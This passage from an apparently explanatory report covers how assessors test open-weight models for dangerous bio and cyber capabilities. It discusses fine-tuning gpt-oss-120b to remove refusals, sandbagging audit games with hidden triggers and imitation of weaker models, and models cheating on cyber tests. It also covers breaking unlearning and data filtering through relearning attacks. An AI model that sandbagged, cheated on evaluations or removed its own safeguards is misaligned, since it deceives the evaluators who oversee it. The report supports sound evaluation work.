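The largest change by far was on the long-form questions, where the score rose from 0% to 62.5% once the model stopped refusing. The browser added about eight points on tacit knowledge. The biology training added less than five points on any test, and its 2.6-point gain on ProtocolQA is about three of the 108 questions. So a good share of the dangerous capability that retraining seems to create was already in the weights, hidden by refusals that an attacker can remove for a few hundred dollars.

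The fine-tuned model did far better than the experts on the long-form questions. On tacit knowledge, it beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' most common answers, which were right 80% of the time. It scored well below the experts on both laboratory tests, which are arguably closest to the practical help a novice would need. Its failures there are evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability.

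OpenAI also compared the model with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. o3 is OpenAI's closed model, which it had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b scored well below o3 on the laboratory tests and about the same on the long-form questions. On tacit knowledge, Wallace and colleagues report that their model was one point ahead, but the table shows o3 one point ahead. The difference is too small to matter. They concluded that gpt-oss-120b was also below High, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed. That conclusion depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly.

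The researchers also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but this didn't raise the scores. OpenAI had reduced the amount of biology material in the original training data, which doesn't seem to have held the model back much.

### SecureBio's outside tests

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model on four more sets of biology questions. Wallace and colleagues report that it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above a commercial research tool from Perplexity. They used the tool, which appears to be built on DeepSeek R1, as a stand-in for R1 with a browser.

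In Papernotes' figures, that lead holds on three of the four tests. On the fourth, virology, R1 with a browser scored 44.8% and the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b scored 36.4%, so the lead across all four is only about one point. The version with its refusals removed but no browser or biology training had scored 42.2% in virology. The drop from 42.2% to 36.4% is about six questions out of 101 and could be chance. But an attacker can keep several versions of a model and use whichever works best on a task, so an assessor should test every version on every task and report the highest score.

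SecureBio also tried open-ended design tasks and manual attacks. According to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio rated gpt-oss-120b less favourably overall than the average scores suggest, and below o3 in reliability and depth. SecureBio's tests are a useful check on OpenAI's own, but because OpenAI had done the retraining, they couldn't show whether someone else's retraining would have made the model more capable.

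### Why the comparison with other open models is lopsided

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the open-weight models used for comparison. R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 also had no browser in the main tests, though the researchers used jailbreaks to get around their refusals.

As with the relative thresholds, the retrained model looks more dangerous next to the others than it is, because they weren't retrained. Its measured lead is too large by whatever a rival would have gained from the same retraining. That gain can't be negative, since an attacker can keep the original model if retraining makes it worse. In tacit knowledge, for example, retraining raised the model's score by 7.7 points, and it now leads Kimi K2 by 1.1. A two-point gain from the same retraining would put Kimi K2 ahead.

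The study thus overstates how much gpt-oss-120b added to the danger from open-weight models. That strengthens its conclusion that the release added little. It also understates how dangerous rival models already were, which is a problem for anyone who uses the scores to decide what to defend against.

The reference models also changed during the study. When SecureBio ran its tests, R1 seemed to be the strongest open model for comparison. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out before OpenAI had finished, and OpenAI found in a follow-up that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b in biology.

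In the version of their paper for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Wallace et al. (2026) conclude that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The evidence supports this for August 2025, but the conclusion is relative to the harm already possible without the release, so it can't support a certificate that the model lacks dangerous biological capabilities.

### Why cyber training added little

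For cyber attacks, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on 264 hacking challenges, in which the model must break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They blocked websites that had solutions so that the model could not look them up with its browser.

Training raised the professional-level score by less than the margin of error. In OpenAI's model card, the result is three percentage points below o3's. The researchers also tried training on another model's successful solutions and having the model choose between several possible next steps, but no method added more than four points.

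More attempts would have helped, though. To estimate how many, Wallace and colleagues used the formula

$$\text{share solved after } k \text{ attempts} = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}},$$

where $p$ is the success rate per attempt and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If $\alpha = 1$, the attempts are independent. If $\alpha = 0.5$, a hundred attempts are worth only ten independent ones. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws on their own computer could afford that, but one attacking a live network would probably get caught.

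OpenAI also used five practice networks, and no model, including o3, completed any of them without help. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each test. If a model fails all 30 attempts at one network, its success rate there could still be up to about 9.5%, by the formula from the previous section. Five networks are also a very small sample, so failing on all five can't rule out success on 45% of similar networks. That every model failed suggests the networks were too hard for the models of the time, but it is weak evidence for a low threshold.

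The model failed because it gave up on promising approaches, wasted time on slow commands and misused its tools. It didn't try the browser 74% of the time, and browsing helped only 4% of the time. Removing refusals couldn't help either, since the model had never refused these tasks. Its main weakness was a lack of general skill at long tasks, which a few hundred hacking exercises were unlikely to fix.

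Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their training data was small and included no real vulnerabilities still unknown to the software's makers. They gave the model only simple tools, and they didn't train it on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. A determined attacker could have tried to overcome all of these limits, so the first two conditions for an upper bound were only partly met.

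### METR's review

OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method before the release. One reviewer, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. METR reports that OpenAI carried out five of those six and partly addressed the other. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but the numbers in METR's table add up to eight. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the outside reviewers, who included SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang.

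The review improved the study. ProtocolQA mattered most, because it was the only one of four earlier biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. If fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b had beaten them, the case for calling it below High would have been much weaker. METR asked for training material closer to that test, and OpenAI added the exercises in finding mistakes. OpenAI also fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and reported more clearly which failures were due to refusals. It declined a suggestion to let the model pick the best of several attempts in all the tests, because it expected little gain.

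For the review, OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. That limit is understandable before a planned release, but it rules out slow work that a patient attacker might do, such as building a large new training set. The early results and transcripts METR received also came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, because OpenAI had not yet run the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

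METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says these terms didn't change its conclusions, but that it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. The comparison concerned the recommendation to explain clearly what makes a model High, which OpenAI had only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "pre-registered" thresholds internally, meaning it had fixed them before the tests, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. An outsider can therefore check whether gpt-oss-120b scored below o3, but not whether it scored below OpenAI's threshold for High.

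The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. Someone else could then make that derivative dangerous for far less money. Under the budget rule described earlier, the start-up's spending could mean that a certificate based on OpenAI's study doesn't cover the derivative.

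### Retraining a 2026 model

As of early December 2026, no outside body appears to have published a test in which it fine-tuned a leading 2026 open-weight model to raise a dangerous capability, so there is no published cost for one either. The Kimi K2.5 evaluation that Nexairi describes comes closest, but the $500 spent there covered only the removal of refusals. OpenAI's model card also leaves cost estimates for its kind of retraining to later work.

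Kimi K3, one of the newest models, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed. At sixteen bytes per weight, full fine-tuning would take about 560 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, just to hold the model and the record of how it is changing. At three dollars per chip-hour, those chips would cost roughly $40,000 a day, or $1.2 million a month. Among attackers, only one like the attacker OpenAI assumed could afford this, and few third-party assessors could.

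Training only an adapter would be much cheaper. Forkast reports that the published weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on 18 such chips, not counting the memory needed for training. The skilled developer's eight-chip server could not hold them, but $17,000 would rent 18 chips for about 13 days. An assessor could do the same, but this would test a much weaker attacker than OpenAI's, and the assessor would have to state that on the certificate.

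Open-weight models have improved a lot since OpenAI's study. No model in that study completed a practice network without help, whereas Kimi K3 completed its one full attack in July 2026 without retraining. The scores aren't directly comparable because the networks were different, but the result shows that an open model can now complete a full attack.

The finding that cyber training adds little may also be out of date. It came from a model that failed mainly because it was bad at long tasks, and newer models are much better at those. Training on hacking exercises could now add more, because newer models can use what they learn. GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 also suggest this, though they were made on a developer's budget. An assessor who has to certify a 2026 model can use OpenAI's method but will need new results.

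## Checking that the test would have found the capability

A low score after retraining is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if a capable model would have scored high on the same test. Medical laboratories check their blood tests for this problem by running samples they know are positive. Assessors of AI models can do the same with models they know have the capability, though good ones are hard to make.

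### Missed capabilities and false alarms

An assessor misses a capability when their best result falls below the threshold but an attacker could get the model past it within the attack budget. An assessor raises a false alarm by reporting a capability that nobody could get from the model within that budget. False alarms can keep a useful model away from hospitals and researchers, but missed capabilities are worse for anyone who relies on a certificate, because nobody can recall the model afterwards.

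Assessors can estimate how often they miss a capability by using positive controls, which are models known to have it. They run the full procedure on each control, with the same prompts, tools, retraining and working hours, and count how often they fail to find the capability. They can estimate the false-alarm rate the same way, using models known to lack the capability. The people running the procedure shouldn't know which model is which, since anyone who knows a capability is there will search longer.

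A control model's capability also has to be hard enough to find. Testing a leading closed model that openly captures 76% of the flags on ExploitBench can show that the testing software works, but not that the assessor would find a capability that prompts don't bring out. The tampering study in the previous section had a suitable control, a Llama model whose suppressed biology knowledge came back under tampering attacks but hardly at all under prompt attacks.

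### What a negative result is worth

Suppose that before testing, an assessor estimates a 30% chance that Heron-27B, an invented model, has the cyber capability. The procedure found the capability in 18 of 20 positive controls, so it misses about 10% of models that have it. Assume it also wrongly detects the capability in 10% of models that lack it.

Out of 1,000 models like Heron, 300 would have the capability, and the procedure would miss 30 of them. It would correctly clear 630 of the other 700. So 30 of the 660 models with a negative result would be dangerous:

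$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 4.5\%.$$

The false-alarm rate hardly affects this figure. If it were 40%, the chance that Heron has the capability would still be only 6.7% after a negative result. The rate matters much more after a positive result, when the chance would be 79% with the lower rate and 49% with the higher one.

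Twenty controls are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. With 18 of 20 detected, the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 68% to 99%. If the procedure finds only 68% of capable models, a negative result leaves a 13% chance that Heron has the capability. To lower that chance from 30% before the test to 1% after it, the miss rate would have to be about 2%. Showing a miss rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 140 controls with no misses.

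Running a different procedure would add more evidence than repeating the same one. Two negative results would reduce the chance of a missed capability to about 0.5% if their errors were independent. Errors from the same procedure usually aren't independent, because a procedure that lacks the right tool or training data will lack it the second time too.

The 30% starting estimate is a judgement. Somebody who started at 60%, perhaps because a closely related model has the capability, would end at 14% after the same negative result. Assessors should publish the number of controls and how many the test found, so that readers can start from their own estimate.

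### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) showed how to make positive controls with a hidden ability. The researchers trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Because the model answered well with the password, they knew it had the ability and could measure how much of it they recovered without the password.

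The programming experiments used a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights that imitated one with 1 billion. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Training on one kind of task could also unlock other kinds, even those with a different password.

Recovery was harder in several cases. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains so little information. When the task was to explain what was wrong with some code, demonstrations never restored full performance. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, also left a gap, however many the researchers used. They point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

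The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. It recovered most of the performance in programming but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. Assessors of dangerous capabilities may well face this problem, since nobody may be able to demonstrate an attack that is beyond human skill. They should report a separate detection rate for each method and use the rate for the method they could apply to the rated model.

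These controls cover only capabilities that some prompt could bring out. They don't show whether an assessor would find a capability that a model gains only through further training.

### A blind test by the UK government

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether assessors can catch a model that hides its true capabilities in a test, which is called sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which performed worse unless the prompt contained a trigger. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two without retraining the models, then another 80 with retraining allowed.

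| Model | Hidden ability | Verdict without retraining | Verdict with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | Cleared | Flagged |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking tasks | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Baobab | No | Flagged | Flagged |
| Maple | No | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Yew | No | Flagged | Flagged |

In the first round, the assessors identified one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the other three models. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the sandbagging model they had missed. In the second round, they again identified one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged two of the other three.

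Two sandbagging models are too few to estimate a detection rate. For one success out of two, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 99%. But the game shows that a capable team with a month of working time can get nearly everything wrong.

Cedar was hard to catch because the first team had trained it to copy the outputs of a real, smaller Llama model, so its mistakes looked ordinary. Oak performed badly when the text describing its tools was indented by the usual four spaces, and well when it was indented by two. The first team had given Baobab and Maple odd habits, such as double negatives and sudden switches of language, to attract suspicion.

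After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on it in both sandbagging models. The assessors had run out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking tasks. Demonstrations of other tasks didn't work, and neither did training the model to stop refusing. An assessor therefore has to fine-tune the model on the kind of task the certificate covers.

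The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was. This is a serious problem for anyone investigating why a model scored low. It matters much less for a certificate with an attack budget, because if one demonstration lifts a model over the threshold, an attacker can do the same. The model therefore fails certification whether it was sandbagging or just had not seen the format before.

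No larger game of this kind appears to have been published by early December 2026, so there are still no good detection rates. Newer work has looked for signs of sandbagging that take less work to find. One method uses probes to look for signals of deception inside the network, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes vary from model to model and don't generalise well across kinds of deception.

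Another check comes from psychologists' tests for faked memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. Guessing would produce a score of 15 or lower only about 1% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models told to underperform didn't score this low. They tended to favour one answer position, which keeps the score near chance if the correct answers are spread evenly across positions.

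Shuffling the options can expose that habit. But *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that a more sophisticated model could imitate both a weaker model's score and its spread of answers. Training a model to copy a weaker one, as the first team did with Cedar, is a practical way to produce this imitation.

### Leaked answers, recognised tests and weak prompts

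A model can score well from memory if its training data included the test's answers. The usual signs are a much higher score on public questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, or a sharp fall in score when someone rewords the public ones. This mostly causes false alarms. But if the positive controls have also memorised the answers, the assessor will find the "capability" in all of them and overestimate how well the procedure works.

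The remedy is to use material that has never been public. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) describes 20 tasks built from a laboratory's private records, in which the model must say what experiment to run next. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test based on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. Private material is scarce, so such tests are small and their results are imprecise. For example, GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria on LabBench, with a 95% interval from 34% to 48%.

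A model can also reach the answer by cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a set of AISI's cyber tests tried shortcuts or forbidden actions. A flag captured that way may not show the skill the task was meant to measure, so assessors have to read the logs, as Concordia AI did for DeepSeek's model.

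A model that recognises a test and then performs worse causes the opposite error, a score that understates its capability. It may mention the test in its written reasoning, or score lower on questions that look dangerous than on equally hard ones that don't. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a direct check. Researchers give a model harmless questions with and without a note presenting them as a dangerous-capability test. The note warns that versions of the model scoring above a ceiling will have the capability removed. The researchers also train the model on invented documents that make the note more believable.

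An assessor can interpret the results of this check by looking at the questions whose outcome changed. Suppose a model gets 30 questions right only without the note and 10 right only with it. If the note made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 0.2% of the time. Equal scores would be less informative, because the model might have recognised the plain version as a test too. In that case, retraining on the task is the best available safeguard, given how well it worked on Cedar and Oak.

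Weak prompts and tools also make a model look less capable than it is. The logs may show answers in the wrong format, tools the model never opened, or attempts it abandoned early. A small change in wording may also shift the score a lot. Reilly and colleagues found that agents rarely chose the right next experiment, though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

Assessors should vary the prompts, tools and time allowed until the best score stops rising. But a hint in the prompt can supply the ability being tested. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating French words, where it is reasonable to ask the model to act as a professional translator but not to include a French–English dictionary in the prompt. Giving the same hint to a model known to lack the capability can help identify this problem. If that model also starts to succeed, the hint is probably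 supplying the ability.

### Whether written biology tests predict help in a laboratory

Even without errors of this kind, a test would be misleading if its benchmark had little to do with the danger. In biology, the usual worry is that a model could help a novice do laboratory work that they couldn't do alone, and written tests measure this only indirectly.

Models have done very well on the written tests. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. On a newer test of laboratory work with human pathogens, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both scored about 60%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report describes a related virology test as measuring knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

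Novices also do better on written and computer-based tasks with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of these tasks, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives the main result as novices with a model being 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. Those rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably includes a statistical adjustment.

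The largest published trial in a real laboratory had a much less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either only the internet or the internet plus leading AI models without safety filters. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that mimic the steps for producing a virus.

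| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

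The trial could also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that they calculate only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If someone thought beforehand that such a doubling was as likely as no effect, a null result should lower their estimate only from 50% to about 40%, assuming a 5% false-alarm rate. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

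The null result may also reflect the limits of 2025 models more than those of novices. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for a step in which they had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that they lacked practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces and then used them. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the practical stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

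They conclude that the models' bad advice was part of the problem, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This is consistent with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a closed model, which concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

People also disagree about how much the need for practical skill protects against harm. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that a novice can learn basic laboratory techniques within weeks and that the expert judgement that takes years may not be necessary to cause harm. Most participants in the trial didn't finish in eight weeks, which is evidence against this argument. But they had no teacher, and a motivated group could spend much longer.

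Other evidence suggests that AI already helps more than the trial found. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and that novices in AISI's internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. The second finding has no comparison figure for novices without a model, so it doesn't show how much AI helped.

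In the trial, models that did well on written tests gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory, so a high written score can be a false alarm. This is less of a problem for a certifier, whose main concern is a model that fails the written test but could still help someone in a laboratory. That seems less likely, since a model that can't answer troubleshooting questions will often give bad advice, but the trial didn't test it because it used only leading models. An assessor can therefore use a written test as a first screen and treat a low score, after serious retraining, as fairly good evidence that the model lacks the capability. After a high score, the assessor can't certify that the capability is absent without a trial or other strong evidence.

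Few assessors can afford a trial for every model. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* proposes running one about every six months to check the benchmarks, and warns that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate real-world effects. Larger studies are possible, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one with 527 teams of non-specialists. A cheaper, partial check is to take a single benchmark task into the laboratory, as *ABC-Bench* (2026) did by having a model plan a DNA assembly on a real robot. For cyber attacks, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants that ended in January 2026.

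### Whether artificial controls are too easy

Critics can object that a password lock only superficially hides an ability the model has just practised, so a single demonstration removes the lock. A natural hidden ability might be much harder to reach, in which case finding 18 of 20 artificial controls would greatly overstate the detection rate. Both research teams acknowledge this. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their locked models still made weak attempts at the task, which reinforcement learning could reward, and that a model with a natural hidden ability might make no such attempts.

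In an experiment meant to answer part of the objection, small models were trained with the lock from the start. They took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later, but the number was still small. This is modest support, because the models had only 18 million weights and did a toy task.

A better reply is that artificial locks closely resemble one real threat, a developer who hides a capability from assessors. But such a developer might also make the model resist retraining, which neither study tested. Artificial controls may also be harder to detect, in one respect, than models that decide to underperform. Those models might write down their reasons where an assessor can read them, whereas the controls are trained directly to underperform and don't need to reason about it.

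None of this gives a detection rate for natural cases, but the controls are still worth running because a procedure that misses easy controls isn't good enough. If the procedure finds them, the assessor should assume a lower detection rate for natural cases and say so. In the Heron example, cutting the assumed rate from 90% to 70% raises the chance of a hidden capability after a negative result from 4.5% to 12.5%. The 70% is a guess, but it is probably closer to the truth than 90%, which assumes that natural cases are as easy to find as artificial ones.

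## When the knowledge was removed or never trained in

Developers can sometimes give an assessor a reason to expect that the capability is absent, which is a different kind of evidence from a test that failed to elicit it. They may have trained the finished model to lose certain knowledge, or kept that knowledge out of its training data. A sound explanation would be very valuable because it would also be evidence that attacks nobody has thought of yet would fail.

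### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose its knowledge of a particular subject. A common method, RMU, changes the signals that pass between the network's layers. When the model reads text on the unwanted subject, the training pushes these signals towards a random pattern, so the later layers can't use them. The training keeps the signals for other text as they were. Circuit breaking, a related method, pushes the signals for the unwanted subject away from their original pattern. After unlearning, the model may do little better than chance on questions about the subject.

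In tamper-resistant training, software repeatedly attacks the model as it trains, for instance by fine-tuning a copy, and the developer adjusts the weights so that these attacks achieve less. The hope was that undoing such a safeguard would take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update of the weights, based on one batch of examples). Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a well-known version in 2024 and, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), tested it against attacks of up to 500 steps.

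Neither approach has held up well. In the tampering study described earlier, a Llama model recovered most of its suppressed biology knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and unlearning had only blocked access to it. A derivative could therefore regain the capability even if its maker had no interest in biology.

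In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues warned that tests of these defences can easily make them look more durable than they are. One reason is that the developer usually chooses the attack. A defence may resist fine-tuning at one learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, and fail at another. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it covers prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates. An assessor who hears that a model "resisted 500 steps" of fine-tuning should ask how many fine-tuning settings the testers tried.

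Unlearning can also look durable when it has badly damaged the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning attacks on 11 versions of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous biology and cyber questions, and a version treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had severely damaged their general abilities. A relearning result therefore means little without scores on ordinary tasks.

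Researchers who develop newer unlearning methods are cautious about them. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) acknowledges that its method does not resist full fine-tuning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents a method designed to resist it, but warns against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee. Assessors should treat unlearning as they treat refusals, by assuming that an attacker will undo it and rating the model on what it can do afterwards.

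### Deep Ignorance

A model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. To test this idea, O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained each on 550 billion tokens, and the models differed mainly in how the researchers had filtered the text. The computing contract for all the training runs was $476,000.

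The filter has two stages. The first searches every training document for 6,178 technical terms, which an AI model extracted from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, which judges whether the text is really about the hazardous subjects. Running both stages throughout added 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

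The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes every document that the term list flags, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The "weak" filter does the same in that phase but uses the classifier in the final phase, when the model trains on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text.

To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other models answered 405 of the items correctly without seeing the question, so the researchers removed those and kept 868. In a second format, they checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability, without ever showing it the four options together.

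| Model | Multiple choice | Options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With a correction for guessing, the unfiltered model could answer about 24% of the multiple-choice questions and the strongly filtered one about 14%. In the second format, both filtered models did about as well as guessing, so some of the remaining 14% may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests. Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. But even the unfiltered model was weak, since Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scores 65% on the same questions. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning material it would otherwise have partly learned.

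The researchers then fine-tuned the models on papers about the hazardous subjects for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training. When they fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of hazardous biology.

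That second result is especially useful for rating reused models. Most people make derivatives for harmless purposes, and a model that lacks the knowledge should still lack it after someone trains it on customer emails. A refusal score or an unlearning result is less safe to apply to a derivative.

The 10,000 steps are less impressive when measured by cost. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of the full fine-tuning runs took about ten hours on a single chip, or $50, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They treat 305 million tokens as enough to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as an amount the models withstood. In either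 case, a skilled developer with $17,000 could afford the computing many times over.

Data may be the real obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training material. That would be beyond the skilled developer's budget, but only one person would have to pay if they then shared the dataset or the retrained model.

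Filtering also didn't stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that included both fine-tuning and the abstracts. An assessor can therefore count filtering as evidence about what a model knows, but not about what it can do when given the right document.

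### A second attack on the same models

O'Brien and colleagues published their models, so others could try to break them. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the strongly filtered and unfiltered models on part of WMDP-Bio for 293 steps. They then repeated the attack on the filtered model after a preparatory step that takes little compute and leaves the model's answers unchanged.

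| Model after the attack | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with preparation | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering. Their results support this for the training questions, where the gap disappeared. On the held-out questions, which better show whether the model learned the subject, the gap narrowed from about 15 points to six. They ran each attack only three times and the scores varied by several points, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. The 54% is also close to the 53% that the unfiltered model scored on the full test before any attack, though the two sets of questions aren't identical.

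The researchers also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had seen all the hazardous text. A developer could do the same, so slow relearning in one test doesn't prove that the developer filtered the training data.

Their mathematical argument is that a model can contain no information about something and still be able to learn it very quickly. Take a toy model with a single weight $\theta$, which has to learn a secret number $y$. If training minimises the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$ with a learning rate of $\gamma$, one step changes the weight to

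$$\theta' = \theta - \gamma(\theta - y).$$

The developer releases the model with $\theta = 0$ whatever the secret $y$ is, so inspecting the model reveals nothing about $y$. But with $\gamma = 1$, a single training step gives $\theta' = y$. The attacker needs to have $y$ in the training data, so restricting access to data is again the main protection. Even with a proof that the knowledge is absent from the weights, the assessor would still have to measure how fast the model can learn it.

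### Why halving the biology data did little for gpt-oss

For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether this made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests but was trained without these cuts. After the researchers trained both to stop refusing, the two models also did about equally well in biology.

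This is compatible with Deep Ignorance, mainly because halving the data is a small reduction. If 200 training documents mention a fact, halving the data leaves 100, which may be plenty for a large model. The Deep Ignorance term list caught about 98% of the hazardous documents in the researchers' tests, and filtering at that rate would leave only four.

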